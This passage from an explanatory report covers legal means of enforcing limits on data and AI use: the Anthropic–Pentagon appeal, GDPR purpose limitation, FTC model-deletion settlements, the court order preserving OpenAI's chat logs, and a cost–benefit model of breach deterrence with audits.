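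Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). As of 20 November the full court had not decided whether to rehear it. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

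Whatever the court decides, neither case can make the Pentagon accept the two limits. Lin stressed that the Pentagon may choose its AI supplier. Anthropic's only real way to defend the limits was to refuse to supply Claude without them, which cost it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

### Does the law on personal data reach further?

A contract binds only the people who agree to it, but data protection law applies to anyone within its scope who handles personal data. Under the **purpose limitation** rule in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not then process it in ways incompatible with those purposes.

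Suppose the hospital that shared its records "for scheduling only" is in Lyon. If the scheduling company trained a new product on them, it would probably break the GDPR as well as its contract. An insurer that bought the records would need its own legal grounds for using them, even though it never promised the hospital anything. Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

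The word "incompatible" is open to interpretation. The GDPR requires companies to consider how closely the new purpose is linked to the old one, how sensitive the data is, and how the new use might affect the people concerned. Companies usually make this assessment themselves before any regulator sees it. The rule is also more lenient towards scientific research, and it doesn't cover truly anonymous data.

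Legal enforcement works best when the new use is public. In July 2024, users of the social network X discovered a setting that let the company train its Grok model on their posts. The Irish regulator took X to court within weeks, and X agreed to stop using the posts it had collected from Europeans between 7 May and 1 August. A company that trained a model quietly on its own servers would have been much harder to catch.

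### Can a court order a model destroyed?

An order to delete misused data achieves little if a company can keep the model it trained on that data. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against companies that deceive consumers, has therefore required some companies to delete both.

The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had misled users about face recognition and broken its promise to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts. A 2021 settlement required the company to delete the photos and the face recognition models it had developed with them, and to confirm the deletion under penalty of perjury. In 2022 the company formerly known as Weight Watchers agreed to delete models built on children's data and to pay $1.5 million. A 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid also required it to tell outside companies to delete photos and models.

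These orders require companies to destroy whole models because nobody can reliably remove one person's data from a trained model, as research on machine unlearning shows. They can be a powerful deterrent, since a leading model may have cost far more than any likely fine. But a regulator may hesitate to ask for one when millions of people depend on the model. All three cases ended in settlements, so they barely tested the limits of the FTC's power. European regulators have also said that they may order a company to erase a model trained on unlawfully used data.

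The FTC can't inspect every backup disk, so it still depends on the company's word. But a false statement under oath can lead to prosecution, which gives executives a stronger reason to be honest than an ordinary contract does. If the developer has already released the weights, deleting its own copy won't affect the copies other people have.

### What if a court forbids deletion?

A court can also force a company to keep data that it had promised to delete. In 2023 *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement. In May 2025 a judge in the case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output logs as possible evidence. The logs included conversations that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. OpenAI objected that the order violated its users' privacy, but a second judge upheld it in June.

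OpenAI's duty to save new conversations ended that September, though it had to keep the logs it had already saved. In January 2026 a judge upheld a further order requiring OpenAI to give the newspapers and other plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

OpenAI didn't break its deletion policy, because the policy made an exception for legal obligations. But few people who deleted a conversation about their health or marriage would have expected a copyright dispute to preserve it. Business customers who had arranged for OpenAI not to store their conversations were unaffected. A hospital should therefore prefer a provider that stores nothing to one that promises to delete everything after 30 days.

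### When does law work best?

A recipient has a financial reason to break a rule when the gain is larger than the expected cost:

gain > d × (w × damages + future business)

Here d is the chance that the provider detects the breach and traces it to the recipient, and w is the chance that the provider then wins in court and collects the money. Future business is what the recipient would lose if the provider stopped dealing with it.

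Suppose, using invented figures, that the scheduling company could gain $2 million by secretly training a product on patient records. The hospital would have a 50% chance of winning and collecting $10 million in damages, and the company expects to earn another $3 million from the hospital if their contract continues.

| Situation | Chance of detection | Expected cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| No audits, contract about to end | 5% | $250,000 |
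| No audits, contract continues | 5% | $400,000 |
| Audits, contract about to end | 30% | $1.5 million |
| Audits, contract continues | 30% | $2.4 million |

The breach becomes unprofitable only when the hospital has both audits and a continuing contract. Doubling the damages to $20 million would make much less difference than adding audits. Without audits, doubling the damages would raise the expected cost of a breach under a continuing contract from $400,000 to $650,000, still far below the gain.

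Audit rights help only if they cover the evidence that would reveal a breach. To detect secret training, the hospital's auditor would need to see the company's training records and who had opened the patient files, not just a certificate. A contract can also set the damages in advance, because a hospital may struggle to prove how much money it lost when someone misused a diagnosis. American courts generally enforce such a sum if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss, but not if it is simply a punishment.

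The provider must also be able to find the recipient, and the recipient must be able to pay. Denuvo could not name the person it had sued for cracking its games. Anthropic named the Chinese companies it accused of distilling Claude, but damages awarded by an American court would be hard to collect from a company whose staff and money are in China. A start-up with $100,000 in the bank has little to fear from a $10 million claim, though the claim might worry its investors.

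A provider can sometimes enforce its terms even when a lawsuit wouldn't work, if the recipient still depends on it. A provider that supplies fresh data, new models or renewable keys can stop supplying them as soon as it discovers a breach, leaving the recipient to decide whether to go to court. This threat is serious for a scheduling company that needs tomorrow's appointments from the hospital, but it was much weaker for the Pentagon, which could buy from other AI companies.
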